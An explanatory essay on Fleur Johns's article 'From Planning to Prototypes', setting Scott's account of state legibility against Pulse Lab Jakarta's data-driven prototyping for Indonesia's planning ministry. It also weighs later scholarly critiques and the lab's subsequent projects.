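# Fleur Johns's "From Planning to Prototypes: New Ways of Seeing Like a State"

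## Scott's account of state planning and the two Jakarta offices

*From Planning to Prototypes: New Ways of Seeing Like a State* is a 2019 *Modern Law Review* article by the legal scholar Fleur Johns on law, development and digital data. Johns argues that governments, non-governmental organisations and international agencies once needed a simplified picture of a society before they acted on it, but now also draw on huge stores of digital data and release rough versions of policies to learn from the response. She adds that scholars' longstanding criticism of state plans barely applies to this newer way of working.

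Johns works on international law, especially where it meets technology and development. She now heads Sydney Law School, which she rejoined in 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *Professor Fleur Johns*. She was at UNSW when she gave an earlier version of the argument as a public lecture at the London School of Economics on 8 February 2017. The lecture had the same title but a somewhat wider scope than the article, which concentrates on law and development. In the event summary, LSE's *From Planning to Prototypes* (2017), she discusses large market players alongside states and international institutions, and asks how critics might limit the "violence and wastage" of the new methods.

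Johns took her subtitle from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the Yale political scientist James C. Scott asked why so many grand schemes to improve human life had failed. She argues that the world has changed since Scott described it.

### How a society becomes legible

In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound that revisits the book's main ideas, Scott gives the example of a small road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, because locals most want to know where a road leads. Several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears only that name cannot tell where to send help. State maps call the road Route 77. A stranger learns nothing about the place from the number but can use it without asking anyone.

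Scott calls the number's effect legibility, which means making people, land and activity simple and uniform enough for a state to record and control. Maps, censuses, land registers, standard measures and permanent surnames serve this purpose.

Before officials had such tools, they knew little about the people they governed. A pint held 0.93 litres in eighteenth-century Paris and 3.33 in Precy-sous-Thil, according to a passage of the book quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, so the same figure in two local records could stand for very different quantities. When Florence tried to list its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, most Tuscans had no family name. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, but only a fifth did in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, farther from the administration that wanted the names. Rulers who could not count what their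 subjects had tended either to demand too much, which provoked flight or revolt, or to raise fewer men and less money than they could have.

Once records were uniform, a few officials in a capital could add up and compare figures from thousands of places they had never visited, and send all of them the same instruction. Scott names the purposes at the start of the book as taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion, in lines quoted in Understanding Society's blog post *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010).

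A single national measure helped peasants as well as tax collectors. Under the old measures, a lord could lend grain in a small basket and insist on repayment in a large one. Scott cites an estimate that the bushel used for the main feudal rent in France grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Slate Star Codex notes, drawing on Scott's book, that complaints about such tricks appear in the lists of grievances the French drew up just before the Revolution.

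But when officials measure something, they often change it. The French tax on doors and windows was based on the sensible assumption that bigger houses have more openings, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury recovered the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but Scott says the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century.

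### The Prussian forest

Scott's first long case in the book is the science of forest management, which foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800 as part of a wider effort to make the finances of princely states more systematic. Their predecessors had divided a forest into as many plots as a tree took years to grow, and had cut one plot a year on the assumption that plots of equal size would yield equal amounts of wood. But the yields differed, the maps were poor, and by the late eighteenth century officials were worried about a shortage.

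All the crown wanted to know about a forest was how much revenue it could draw from the timber each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first serious attempt to calculate this. He had a sample plot carefully surveyed, then sent assistants through it side by side to mark every tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could subtract those left over to count the trees in each class. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to work out how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each class contained, and checked their answers against real trunks. A forester could now produce an inventory at his desk by multiplying the count in each class by the volume of its standard tree, adding the results, and scaling the total from the plot to the whole forest. With assumptions about growth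 and price, he could also forecast income.

The tables omitted the leaves that villagers fed to their cattle, the fruit they ate, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and the twigs they made into fences, along with the birds, insects and undergrowth. Scott accepts that all analysis leaves things out, and at first these omissions were only on paper. The foresters then took the decisive step of making the forest match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Work crews with little experience could now follow a few written rules, and merchants could buy logs of even size.

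Planting only Norway spruce was profitable for a long time. A crop might take eighty years to mature, and the first made so much money that hardly anyone tried to bring the mixed forest back. The villagers lost their grazing, food and medicines early on, but the foresters' problems began with the second planting. The first spruces had lived off soil that the old forest had built up over a very long time, and once the fallen wood, the undergrowth and much of the animal life had gone, little was left to renew it. Pests that specialised in spruce had plenty to feed on, and storms did more damage to stands of a single age. Scott quotes a 20 to 30 per cent loss in production over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters kept planting one species, but they put up nest boxes for the missing birds and introduced ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after.

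The forest is a single case, and Scott himself calls its story a parable. He concedes that the plan never took hold completely, since people nearby continued to graze animals and gather firewood. The economist Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott did not look across the North Sea to England, where systematic experiment during the agricultural revolution taught farmers how to rotate crops and keep up their yields. The question is fair, because both countries had measurement and expertise, so these cannot by themselves explain the German failure. The forest does show a mechanism by which such plans can fail. People with power over a complicated thing record the one part they care about, rebuild the thing around that part, and find out much later what the other parts did.

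### From trees to people

Scott attributes the worst human disasters to a combination of four conditions. The first is legibility, which gives the state the capacity to carry out a plan. The second is high modernism, his name for a strong confidence that experts can redesign society by a rational plan. The other two are an authoritarian state willing to impose the plan and a population too weak to resist it. On this account, a good census would not lead a state with a free press to collectivise its farms by force.

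One of Scott's cases is Tanzania, where Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. The government hoped to provide schools, hospitals and clean water there, and could also tax the farmers more easily. As DeLong recounts from the book, officials put many of the villages near roads, on land unfamiliar to the farmers or unsuited to their crops. Farmers lived too far from their fields to watch over them, and crowding encouraged cholera in people and epidemics in livestock.

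The farmers' losses included practical knowledge. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the know-how that people gain through long experience of a particular setting. His everyday example, in *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from written instructions alone because it takes constant small adjustments. A farmer's sense of when to plant on one hillside is similar, and much of it is useless on another. Planners easily destroy such know-how because their records leave it out. They do not count its loss as a harm, and they break up the settled work through which people use it and pass it on. This damages the plan too, since in Scott's view every formal scheme depends on informal skill that it does not account for and cannot produce.

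### The remedy that critics drew

Scott denies that he is making "a blanket case" against planning. Near the end of the book he offers modest practical advice, which Working Library's *Take small steps* reproduces. He suggests taking small steps and observing the result of each before the next, preferring measures that can be undone, leaving room for surprises, and assuming that the people who join a project later will know how to improve it. Understanding Society similarly recommends attending to local knowledge, distrusting total schemes, and letting the people a policy affects help design it.

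Lawyers who study development have made the same kind of appeal, opposing universal plans by pointing to the history of the place, its language, and the experience of the people at the bottom. Johns lists "appeals to history, context, language [and] the grassroots" among the standard tools of criticism. Leiter and Petersmann (2022) take up this phrase in *Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance*.

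Scott's readers have found his advice less developed than his diagnosis. In *High Modernism made our world*, a Programmable Mutter piece written just after Scott's death in 2024, the political scientist Henry Farrell praises the critique but says that Scott never offered an equally compelling account of how to keep the benefits of modern states and markets while limiting the harm. DeLong complains that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already explained why central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among individuals, and that Scott gives him too little credit. Neither objection damages the forestry case. It matters more for Johns's purposes that Scott's remedy assumes its opponent is an official with a finished plan who does not want to hear from the locals. Scott's first two rules, small steps and easy reversal, would be less of an obstacle to an official with no finished plan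 to defend.

### BAPPENAS and Pulse Lab Jakarta

Johns finds both sorts of official in Jakarta. Her example of planning is BAPPENAS, Indonesia's national development planning ministry, and her example of prototyping is Pulse Lab Jakarta, a data laboratory a short walk away. Prototyping means releasing a rough working version of a policy or tool to learn from the response, then revising or dropping it.

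The two offices are formally connected. The United Nations and BAPPENAS set up the lab together in late 2012, according to Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Annual Report 2016* (2018), and UN Global Pulse's press release *Pulse Lab Jakarta Transforms as United Nations Global Pulse Asia Pacific* (2023) describes it as their joint facility. On the United Nations side, the lab belongs to UN Global Pulse, an innovation programme founded in 2009. The Secretary-General's office managed the programme, according to UN News' *Ban urges greater use of data and new technologies* (2011).

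Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, explained the programme's purpose to the General Assembly in November 2011. In *Secretary-General's remarks at General Assembly Briefing on the Global Pulse Initiative*, he recalled that during the economic crisis of 2009, hardship had spread across borders faster than the usual statistics could track, and that by the time officials had firm evidence about households, the harm was often done. Meanwhile, people everywhere were producing data by using their phones and by buying and selling. Companies already analysed this data to understand their customers in real time, and Ban wanted the United Nations to do the same for people who were losing jobs, falling ill or going hungry. Indonesia and Uganda were to try it first.

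Ban's problem is similar to that of the Florentine tax officials, in that a government does not know enough about its people to act well, but the proposed solution is quite different. Beckmann had to send men into the forest with nails, and Florence had to question its households. Global Pulse would instead look for signals in the traces that people leave for their own reasons, whatever form those traces take. The aims that Pulse Lab Jakarta lists for the programme include tools for monitoring events in real time, joint research to test new methods, and partnerships with private firms for data and expertise.

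Johns opens the article by walking the reader back and forth between the two offices, across one of the busiest intersections in the city. The walk serves her purpose because the offices have so much in common. They are in the same country, both work on development, and the ministry is a founder of the lab. Any difference in how their staff work therefore has to lie in style, rather than in national politics or the goal of development. Johns uses "style" to mean the recurring pattern in how people think, write and carry out law and policy, as distinct from the content of that law and policy. The walk also fits her view that one learns how institutions now see by watching people, such as the staff of these two offices, do their ordinary work.

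Two offices are not enough to show how far the change has spread, so Johns's wider claim about states and international institutions needs other evidence. Johns also writes that states "continue to plan", using prototypes alongside plans rather than in place of them.

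## How governing by prototype works

BAPPENAS and Pulse Lab Jakarta often pursue the same goals. In 2018 the lab began a series of projects with private companies on priorities from Indonesia's National Medium-Term Development Plan, according to *Accelerating Analytic Partnerships for Development and Humanitarian Action*, its report on 2017 to 2019. For Johns, the two offices differ in how they work.

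### What Johns means by style

Johns's interest in style extends to "more than text", a phrase that *Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance* quotes. Style includes the wording of a policy, along with the routines, equipment and habits of mind that make a way of working seem normal in an office. A planner's work may centre on a long official document and a data scientist's on a stream of tweets, even if both want fewer people to go hungry.

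By using the concept of style, Johns avoids choosing between two common ways of explaining what institutions do. Critical theorists tend to ask who is responsible, while structuralists point to social systems that shape what any individual can do. A style is somewhere between the two. No single analyst at the lab invented the habit of releasing early versions, but each of them can follow it, change it or drop it.

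The price is some vagueness. Johns describes the conditions that make up a style as "elastic and inconstant", and it is hard to say what evidence would show that something so elastic had stayed the same. Pottage, in *The Charismatic Prototype*, warns that anyone who has prototyping in mind soon begins to "see it at work everywhere". It therefore helps to split Johns's description into steps that one can check separately:

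1. States once had to make a population legible before they could act on it.
2. They now draw on huge quantities of digital data from many sources, much of which private companies collect and filter.
3. Patterns in this data can prompt action before anyone has a stable picture of the population.
4. States and international institutions release rough versions of policies and revise them according to the response.
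5. So they now see through a succession of snapshots as well as through maps.

### Acting on an incomplete picture

Scott's cases provide evidence that large-scale planned intervention by states once depended on legibility, and Johns needs only that claim. Taken literally, "precondition" is too strong a word for what Scott found, because rulers without registers still taxed and conscripted people, though clumsily. But they could not redesign a whole countryside from the capital.

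The new data differs from a census in both form and ownership. Johns writes of "unstructured, digital data in immense volumes" that passes through "proprietary filters and metrics". Data is unstructured when nobody has sorted it into fields such as age or income. Beckmann chose his five tree sizes before his assistants entered the forest, but a tweet or a photograph arrives without such categories. Companies owned most of the large data sets that Pulse Lab Jakarta had in 2019. The lab relied almost entirely on social media when it began operating in 2013, but by 2019 it had more than two dozen sources, including phone networks, ride-hailing services and financial technology firms.

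Even the planning ministry, BAPPENAS, relies on these filters. In 2018 its officials wanted to know what the public thought of foreign loans and the electricity service, so the lab analyzed tweets with Crimson Hexagon, a commercial analytics platform. The answers depended on who uses Twitter, which keywords the analysts chose, and how software the ministry did not own sorted the results.

Official statistics are still in use, and the new data doesn't cover everyone. When the lab used location-stamped tweets to estimate commuting among the ten cities of Greater Jakarta, it adjusted the results for population and Twitter use, then checked them against the statistics bureau's commuting records. For eight of the ten cities, it correctly identified the two most popular destinations. A similar project in the Maldives failed because too few people on the island of Hulhumalé posted location-stamped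 tweets.

Johns then makes her boldest claim, that legibility is no longer "a precondition for action". The sentence appears in both the summary of her lecture and the abstract of the article. She links the change to an "attentiveness to emergent patterns of all kinds". In one project of this type, the lab searched Twitter activity at eight places in Greater Jakarta for anything unusual, and only then compared what it found with known events. The search detected, among other things, the Sundays when the city closes roads to cars. The lab hoped the same method could give officials early warning of an emergency.

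The stakes were higher in Vanuatu in August 2018, when the volcano on the island of Ambae erupted again and the government asked where people had gone. Pulse Lab Jakarta had already been studying records from the phone operator Digicel, which let it estimate where subscribers had fled without anyone first registering the evacuees. The lab reports that it delivered these estimates while the state of emergency was still in force.

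But the lab's work in Samoa suggests how much preparation such speed requires. The lab had hoped to follow people's movements during Cyclone Gita, but the cyclone season ended before it had bought a server and installed it at the phone company's data warehouse. The analysts prepared for the next season instead, by mapping the storm shelters to see which phone towers might become overloaded and working out how subscriber density related to population density. This is the kind of work that Scott calls making a place legible. Johns's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Officials can now act before they have identified or counted the people concerned, as long as somebody has already made the towers, the shelters and the phone company's records usable.

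### From start-ups to public policy

Johns also claims that states have changed how they act by borrowing a way of working from business. The article's abstract, as reproduced on the website The Living Library, refers to business development methods that "prefer prototypes over plans". Johns calls the attitude behind them a "lean start-up mentality", after the method that the entrepreneur Eric Ries popularised in a 2011 book.

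In *Situating the construct of lean start-up* (2019), Contigiani and Levinthal credit Steve Blank with the original idea of the lean start-up and Ries with developing it more fully. A founder who follows the lean method first writes down the assumptions on which the business depends, such as who would want the product, and then makes the smallest thing that could prove them wrong, whereas a founder with a conventional business plan decides what to build, for whom and at what price before building it. Ries calls this smallest thing a minimum viable product, an early version from which the company can learn a meaningful amount about its customers with the least effort.

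If customers ignore the product, the founder can "pivot", which Ries defines as a "change in strategy without a change in vision". For example, the company might offer the same software to different buyers or charge for it differently. Once the product has found its market, the company searches less widely and starts to grow. Research on whether this beats planning is still at an early stage. Contigiani and Levinthal cite an experiment by Eesley and Wu in which students who planned did better in the short term, while those who adapted as they went did better in the longer term.

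Staff at public innovation labs saw a use for prototyping in government. In *Moving beyond prototypes*, Schjørring proposed it on behalf of MindLab, an innovation unit that worked across the Danish government. When a problem makes the news, politicians have to show leadership at once, and civil servants who lack the time to solve it offer them a symbolic policy. Schjørring suggested instead launching something small but real, and saying openly that it is a first attempt.

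The model came from a British charity, New Horizon Youth Centre, which had the idea of giving homeless young people free night bus tickets so that they could shelter on circular routes. A city that did this would soon discover how other passengers, staff and bus owners reacted to the use of a public space as a shelter. It could then decide whether to try it elsewhere. However, Schjørring admitted to having "yet to see" a public organisation launch such a policy intentionally. Even the charity had not thought of its tickets as a test. The essay is good evidence that the idea had reached people who advise governments, but not that governments were acting on it.

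International institutions had adopted the language by 2017. That year, the United Nations Development Programme's innovation facility wrote that innovation "means iterative design" and quoted the economist Eric Beinhocker's advice to treat strategy as "a portfolio of experiments", as *Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance* notes. We cannot tell from a statement of method how many policies anyone made that way, and Johns does not claim that governments now make all their policies like this.

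The method also changed as it moved from start-ups to the United Nations. Contigiani and Levinthal stress that a lean start-up pursues one product at a time and has to find a market before its money runs out. An investor who backs several start-ups holds a portfolio. A UN agency with dozens of experiments looks more like the investor, but it has no sales figures to use in deciding which ones to stop.

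Pulse Lab Jakarta ran into this problem. It carried out 66 projects in three years. When the staff reviewed them in late 2019, about 70 per cent of those presenting projects said they had taken no part in deciding to do them, and many did not know what strategic purpose their projects served. The lab concluded that it had lacked a clear direction, or in Ries's terms, enough vision.

### Plan, pilot and prototype

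A flood project in the Indonesian city of Bandung shows how a prototype differs from a plan or a pilot. In 2018 the lab, the city's communications department and a local design firm, Labtek Indie, tested a map-based dashboard of flood information with the people who would produce and use the data. Under a plan, the city would have specified, paid for and built the dashboard. In a pilot, it would have installed a finished dashboard in one district and measured the results before deciding whether to extend it.

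The partners instead let people's reactions change what they were making. By the end they had dropped the idea of a dashboard and proposed an electronic message board at traffic lights to direct people around a flood. They sent the department a short design for it.

Stanford Law School draws a similar distinction between pilots and prototypes in a discussion of policy prototyping. Governments have run pilots since the 1960s, and these tend to be fairly settled designs with a fixed end. A prototype comes earlier and costs less, and its makers want to learn about an idea's strengths and weaknesses rather than to finish it. The discussion suggests that Finland's two-year trial of a basic income for unemployed people could count as a prototype, but by the school's own definition it seems much closer to a pilot. The participants received the same monthly payment throughout, and officials did not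 redesign the scheme as the responses came in.

Prototyping also changes the usual order of policy-making. In the textbook version, officials define a problem, put it on the agenda, draft a policy, adopt it, carry it out and evaluate it. With a prototype, they evaluate the policy while still drafting it. Stanford Law School identifies the culture of public organisations as an obstacle, because people there regard having to review a policy as a failure. Ministers are also probably more likely than startup founders to be criticised for changing course.

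Johns uses "prototype" more broadly than Schjørring, for whom a prototype stays inside the civil service and only a minimum viable product reaches the public. Johns's lecture summary refers to the "release" of policy mock-ups and the "rapid evaluation of their reception", so at least some of the prototypes she has in mind already affect people when officials start to learn from them.

### Snapshots and maps

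Johns concludes that the state now looks at the world through "a succession of rapid-fire snapshots", and writes that it "no longer aspires to make its own maps". The claim about maps has to be read with her statement that states continue to plan. On its own, it would be false of Indonesia, whose statistics bureau produces the records that the lab checks tweets against.

An inflation dashboard that Pulse Lab Jakarta built for BAPPENAS fits the combined version well. Official inflation reports come out a few weeks late, which delays responses to a sudden rise. The dashboard uses commodity prices, social media and news reports to estimate inflation in the meantime. The lab handed the prototype to the ministry's Directorate of State Finance and Monetary Analysis, where officials still get the official figure but can now consult the dashboard's estimates while they wait for it.

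Johns's conclusion combines the use of new data with the use of prototypes, but either can happen without the other. A ministry can study millions of tweets and put the results into an ordinary plan, and a lab can make a prototype without a large data set. For example, the lab used ethnographic research and a workshop to design an emergency kit to help communities cope with wildfire smoke. The kit had a mask, goggles, material for sealing gaps and a home-made air filter. Testing Johns's whole description requires a case that combines new data and prototypes.

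### How a haze map became a disaster platform

The lab's disaster software began as Haze Gazer, a response to the forest and peat fires that can cover parts of Indonesia in smoke. It combined satellite images with social media to show where fires were burning, how thick the haze was in populated areas, where the most vulnerable people lived and how residents were coping. The lab installed one version in the situation room of the President's Executive Office as part of an early warning system. In 2017 the lab opened the tool to the public and added a version for mobile phones.

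In the same year the lab adapted the idea for cyclones. The new tool, CycloMon, showed satellite information about a storm's path alongside the text, pictures and video that people posted about it. A year later the lab was building on CycloMon to make DisasterMon, which also covered earthquakes and floods and had a layer for planning supply deliveries.

By the time Pulse Lab Jakarta launched a platform called MIND in 2019, the platform's purpose had changed too. The lab explains that it first intended the platform for monitoring disasters, but that as it refined the prototype and added features, the platform became a way to manage information for disaster responders.

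MIND starts when it receives an alert from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, an international warning service. The software collects public tweets with a location inside the affected area. It searches news articles about the disaster for words such as "victims" and "deaths", and extracts the numbers to estimate casualties. It uses Google Trends data to show what people are searching for, which can help the authorities decide what to tell them. It also uses OpenStreetMap and a route planner to suggest how to move aid between places such as airports, ports, hospitals and schools.

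These inferences are useful in the first hours, when little else is available, but they can easily be wrong. People in a village that has lost its phone signal can't tweet, and journalists report deaths from the places they can reach. A lack of reports could mean that an area is unharmed or that it has been hit hardest. The lab sensibly designed MIND to complement existing disaster tools.

MIND closely matches Johns's account of seeing. The authorities get a picture before they have surveyed the damage, and they produce almost none of it themselves. Even the map comes from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. But the software could not suggest a route unless someone had already recorded the roads and hospitals.

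MIND fits her account of policy-making less closely. The lab revised the software repeatedly, but it describes what changed more clearly than whose reactions led to the changes. MIND is also a tool for officials. Unlike a new tax or benefit, no version of it changed what anyone owed the state or could claim from it.

At the launch, Pulse Lab Jakarta invited organisations to test MIND, and several disaster management authorities expressed interest, though this does not show that they went on to use it regularly. The lab wants its partners to see what is possible and then adopt, maintain or modify a prototype themselves, but it concedes that they have a "mixed track record" of doing so. It never expects them to keep a prototype indefinitely in its original form. The lab considered giving partners continuous support but feared this would turn it into a full-time contractor with little left to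 spend on new prototypes.

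## Whether prototypes replace plans

The lab's difficulty getting partners to maintain its prototypes is relevant to a dispute about what Johns saw in Jakarta. In 2022 *Law and Critique* devoted a special issue to her article. The editors agree that she identified an important change in global governance, but two of the papers question her description of it. Desai and Lang argue that prototypes depend on plans and add to them. Leiter and Petersmann argue that prototypes built to spread around the world retain some of the worst features of planning.

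### The lab as an attachment

Desai and Lang re-examined Pulse Lab Jakarta using annual reports, blogs and project documents, without fieldwork. They say they are not testing whether Johns was right. They offer another description of the lab as a "modular attachment", a tool that is added to an existing planning system and can easily be removed or replaced. They compare it to a drill or screwdriver attachment for a power tool, which adds a function the motor lacks but needs the motor to work.

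The earliest evidence is an imaginary scenario that Robert Kirkpatrick, the director of UN Global Pulse, wrote in 2010 for a meeting of about 100 people from UN agencies, technology companies, charities and universities. In the scenario, a global crisis has begun, and Global Pulse staff notice worrying movements in the UN's food security indicators. Some months later their software detects rising food prices, more questions about the price of fertiliser, and people cashing in food vouchers faster than usual. Past crises suggest that families will soon take girls out of school to work, so the staff text teachers to ask them to watch for absences. The government sends a team to survey households, then provides extra vouchers and school meals.

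Almost everything in the scenario relies on earlier planning. Somebody had to set up the voucher scheme, staff the schools, train the survey team and design the indicators that gave the first warning. Kirkpatrick was promoting an idea, so the scenario is poor evidence of what the labs went on to do, and Desai and Lang don't use it that way. But it does show that the head of the programme imagined the programme as an aid to planners from the start.

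### Savings, street vendors and a map

Desai and Lang counted 111 projects by the lab since 2015, including 15 on physical infrastructure and 11 on disaster management. They looked closely at only one group, on financial inclusion, which means getting people without bank accounts to use formal financial services. Indonesia had adopted a national strategy for this in September 2016, with the aim of having financial institutions serve 75 per cent of adults by 2019. So the lab was working in a field that already had a plan, a target and a national council to coordinate them.

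The lab worked with the UN Capital Development Fund to analyse 6.5 million savings and loan records from four financial firms in Cambodia, covering 2.3 million customers, to find out why poorer people made so little use of formal financial services. In Java, the lab's researchers instead interviewed 116 micro-merchants, such as street food vendors and small shopkeepers, most of them women. The merchants cared more about convenience than about cost or risk. They also planned for the short term and thought financial services were for the long term.

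The interviews led to a competition for financial technology firms. Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Phase One Completion Report* credits it with bringing their services to nearly 5,000 small entrepreneurs in ten provinces. Desai and Lang focus on a question the researchers did not ask, which is whether merchants had ever felt they needed a payment app. The interviews explain only what makes merchants start using one. Johns stresses that institutions now respond to patterns as they emerge, but here the national strategy and the international indices of financial inclusion had determined what counted as a problem before anyone looked at the data.

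A savings campaign called #TabunginAja ("just save it") comes closer to a policy prototype, because the partners tried something on the public and measured the response. Between 2018 and 2020, the lab, the council's secretariat and the Behavioural Insights Team sent social media messages asking banking agents, who offer basic banking on a bank's behalf, to encourage customers to save their loose change. Few agents changed what they told customers, and the evaluation found no evidence that people saved more.

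In the project report, the partners nevertheless drew general design lessons for the secretariat's staff, such as testing before implementing at scale. Desai and Lang conclude that the lab was really offering the council a way of working. A failed trial doesn't count against that way of working, since the reason to run a trial is to find out cheaply that an idea doesn't work. But for prototypes to count as a way of governing, the council should have done something differently because of the result. Desai and Lang report only that its staff learned some principles.

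The first version of Pulse Lab Jakarta's financial access map showed cash machines, banks, banking agents and post offices in the city of Yogyakarta and the district of Bima. An official could tick a box to see how many there were per adult, or how long it took to drive to the nearest one. The designers left room for more layers, such as poverty or internet signal strength. The lab presents the map as an example of how it learned to fit a prototype into a partner's own system.

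Desai and Lang found that the map then fell largely out of use, partly because its data were incomplete and outdated. By the time they wrote, a project with Asian Development Bank funding was expanding the map and tying it more closely to the secretariat's work. Several of the lab's other prototypes had also fallen largely out of use, so the lab began to take on fewer projects and spend more time on the training and support that keep a tool in use.

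The map is good evidence for Desai and Lang's view. Nothing in their account suggests that financial inclusion policy stalled while the map went unused, as one would expect if the map were an attachment to that policy. To be useful again, the map needed steady funding, staff and upkeep, all of which require planning.

Their choice of projects favours their conclusion, though. In a field with a national strategy and established indices, almost anything a small lab does will look like a supplement. The disaster work would have been a harder test, because on Ambae the lab estimated where people had fled before anyone had registered them.

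The same pattern appears outside finance. With UN Women, Pulse Lab Jakarta studied how women travel home after night shifts, then held a workshop in Medan. Participants recommended treating bus stops as part of a wider system of public safety. In December 2019 Medan announced that it would adopt some of their recommendations, and the transport ministry passed them on to five other cities. The lab admits that the timing was a coincidence. The ministry was already preparing a bus programme for those six cities, and the workshop's ideas became policy through that programme.

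Attachments can still change the planners. A phone works with a virtual reality headset only if someone has designed the phone to do so. Similarly, a ministry that wants to add and drop tools easily needs suitable data formats, procedures and staff. Desai and Lang suspect that the lab's larger effect may be to push ministries in this direction. A ministry that made these changes would be quite different, even if it still published five-year plans.

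Desai and Lang are closer to Johns than the title of her article suggests, since she accepts that planning continues. She does not claim that prototypes have replaced plans, which the financial inclusion projects would refute. Their remaining disagreement is about where to look for what is new. Johns finds it in the lab, while Desai and Lang find it in the connection between the lab and the ministry.

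### Prototypes built to be copied

Leiter and Petersmann make a different objection in *Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance*. They accept that a turn towards prototypes is visible, but doubt that it breaks with the high modernism of Scott's planners.

Their case is Tech for Our Planet, a competition that the British government's Cabinet Office ran in 2021 with PUBLIC, a company that promotes start-ups' technology for solving public problems. Start-ups proposed digital tools for five climate challenges, including cutting energy use and managing land and waste better. Ten of them ran rapid pilots with outside partners from August to October. In November they presented the results at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. One entry used cheap sensors to map the sounds of insects, to help farmers and gardeners look after pollinators.

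Leiter and Petersmann examine another entry, Earth Blox, in more detail. It lets people search satellite data by dragging and dropping items from a menu. Someone interested in deforestation in Germany gets images already coded for deforestation, along with coloured graphs and a few written statements. The images come from Google Earth Engine, a huge catalogue of satellite and map data. The developers compared their product to LEGO because each user can combine the same pieces differently.

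Leiter and Petersmann see the identical pieces as the problem. Earth Blox promises information in its context, but users never see the many decisions that turned a satellite image into a picture of "deforestation". Using the tool in another country assumes that those decisions hold equally well there. Scott called this kind of knowledge *techne*. It consists of small, explicit steps that anyone can check, and it is supposed to be the same everywhere, whereas practical know-how belongs to a particular place. Investors want a product that will sell in many countries, which gives a start-up a strong reason to prefer *techne* and makes the local pilot a stage in developing a general product.

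Leiter and Petersmann's argument is convincing about the incentives of start-ups but less so about the consequences. Prussian foresters did their damage when they replanted the forest to match their tables. If a tool measures tree cover the same way everywhere, governments can still respond differently to what it measures, just as villages could use the same national system of weights and grow different crops. Leiter and Petersmann also rely on how the companies described and sold their products, which shows what the companies hoped for but little about what happened when governments used the tools.

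Pulse Lab Jakarta's experience suggests that a prototype can spread without being copied exactly. With the World Food Programme, it built a platform called VAMPIRE to map droughts in Indonesia, their effects on markets, and how people were coping. The government came to use it as one source for its food security policy. The two organisations then developed a version for Sri Lanka, which Pulse Lab Jakarta says was "not a simple replication", because it had to suit different technical and political conditions. This answers part of the objection, although both versions are still based on the premise that an official can understand a drought from a map.

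### Two offices and a longer history

Johns treats BAPPENAS and Pulse Lab Jakarta as each representing something much larger. The special issue's editors ask where a style begins and ends, since it might belong to one office, to the whole United Nations, or to a period of history. Other scholars have reported a similar change, but David Chandler's account also comes from a study of Jakarta and Mark Duffield's concerns UN Global Pulse, so they add less independent support than accounts of unrelated cases would.

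The editors do find resemblances elsewhere. At a former shipyard in Amsterdam, a consultancy uses sensors to track how people consume resources and to test changes. The UK Home Office combines data from many sources to look for patterns of suspicious behaviour at the border. These cases show that interest in patterns extends well beyond development work. They are weaker evidence about prototypes, since a border agency can search for patterns every day under rules it never revises. The editors also take the Glasgow competition to suggest that prototyping may describe only the early phase of a policy, before officials try to apply it widely and want the control that plans give them.

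In *State Changes: Prototypical Governance Figured and Prefigured*, published in the same issue, Johns gives a short "prehistory" of governing by prototype in the UN sanctions of the late twentieth century, which stand out for their "continual tweaking" and for how well they withstood criticism. The embargo on Iraq is the best-known example from those years. The Security Council imposed it in 1990, agreed in 1995 that Iraq could sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, and kept adjusting the terms as critics documented the suffering of civilians.

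The sanctions help Johns by extending her argument from two offices in Jakarta to binding law, where a revision changes what people may buy and sell. But if the UN was already governing by constant revision before the era of big data, digital data cannot have created this style of governing, though it may have made revision faster. Also, not every policy that officials revise is a prototype. The Security Council imposed the embargo on Iraq to force a government to comply, and learning from the response was at most a by-product.

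### What became of the lab

The lab's later history is a further test. In June 2023 it became UN Global Pulse Asia Pacific, a regional centre still based in Jakarta. By then it had made more than 100 prototypes, according to UN Global Pulse. The planning ministry supported the change, citing the growing demand for evidence-based innovation and policy-making (BAPPENAS 2023).

By then, BAPPENAS was using the lab to help it plan, even though Johns's article treats the lab as an example of prototyping and the ministry as an example of planning. In a statement in UN Global Pulse's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the ministry calls the lab's help with strategic foresight "critical" at a time when it was writing Indonesia's long-term development plan for 2025 to 2045. Strategic foresight is the practice of working through several possible futures before choosing a policy. "Critical" may be too strong,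 since partners tend to be generous in each other's annual reports.

One of the centre's more recent projects supports Indonesia's free school meals. The programme began as a flagship promise in the 2024 presidential election, according to The Jakarta Post's *Strengthening the free meals program through women and communities* (2025). Root (2025) calls it the government's biggest nutrition project yet in *Inside Indonesia's plan to feed 83 million people for free*. UN Indonesia reports in *Nine ways the UN supports the Free Nutritious Meals programme in Indonesia* that UN Global Pulse built a decision support system for BAPPENAS to improve the programme's planning.

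This is almost exactly what Desai and Lang would predict. A politician promised the policy, a ministry plans how to carry it out, and the lab's successor supplies a tool. Yet the project could also be Johns's best example. UN Global Pulse's *Data-Driven Decision Support for Indonesia’s Free Nutritious Meals Programme* describes the system as combining official and unconventional data to direct meals to the right people and adapt the programme as it runs. If officials adapt it this way, they will be revising a policy that affects tens of millions of people, which is far more than the lab achieved with its dashboards. So far the developers have described what the system makes possible, but not which decisions it has changed.

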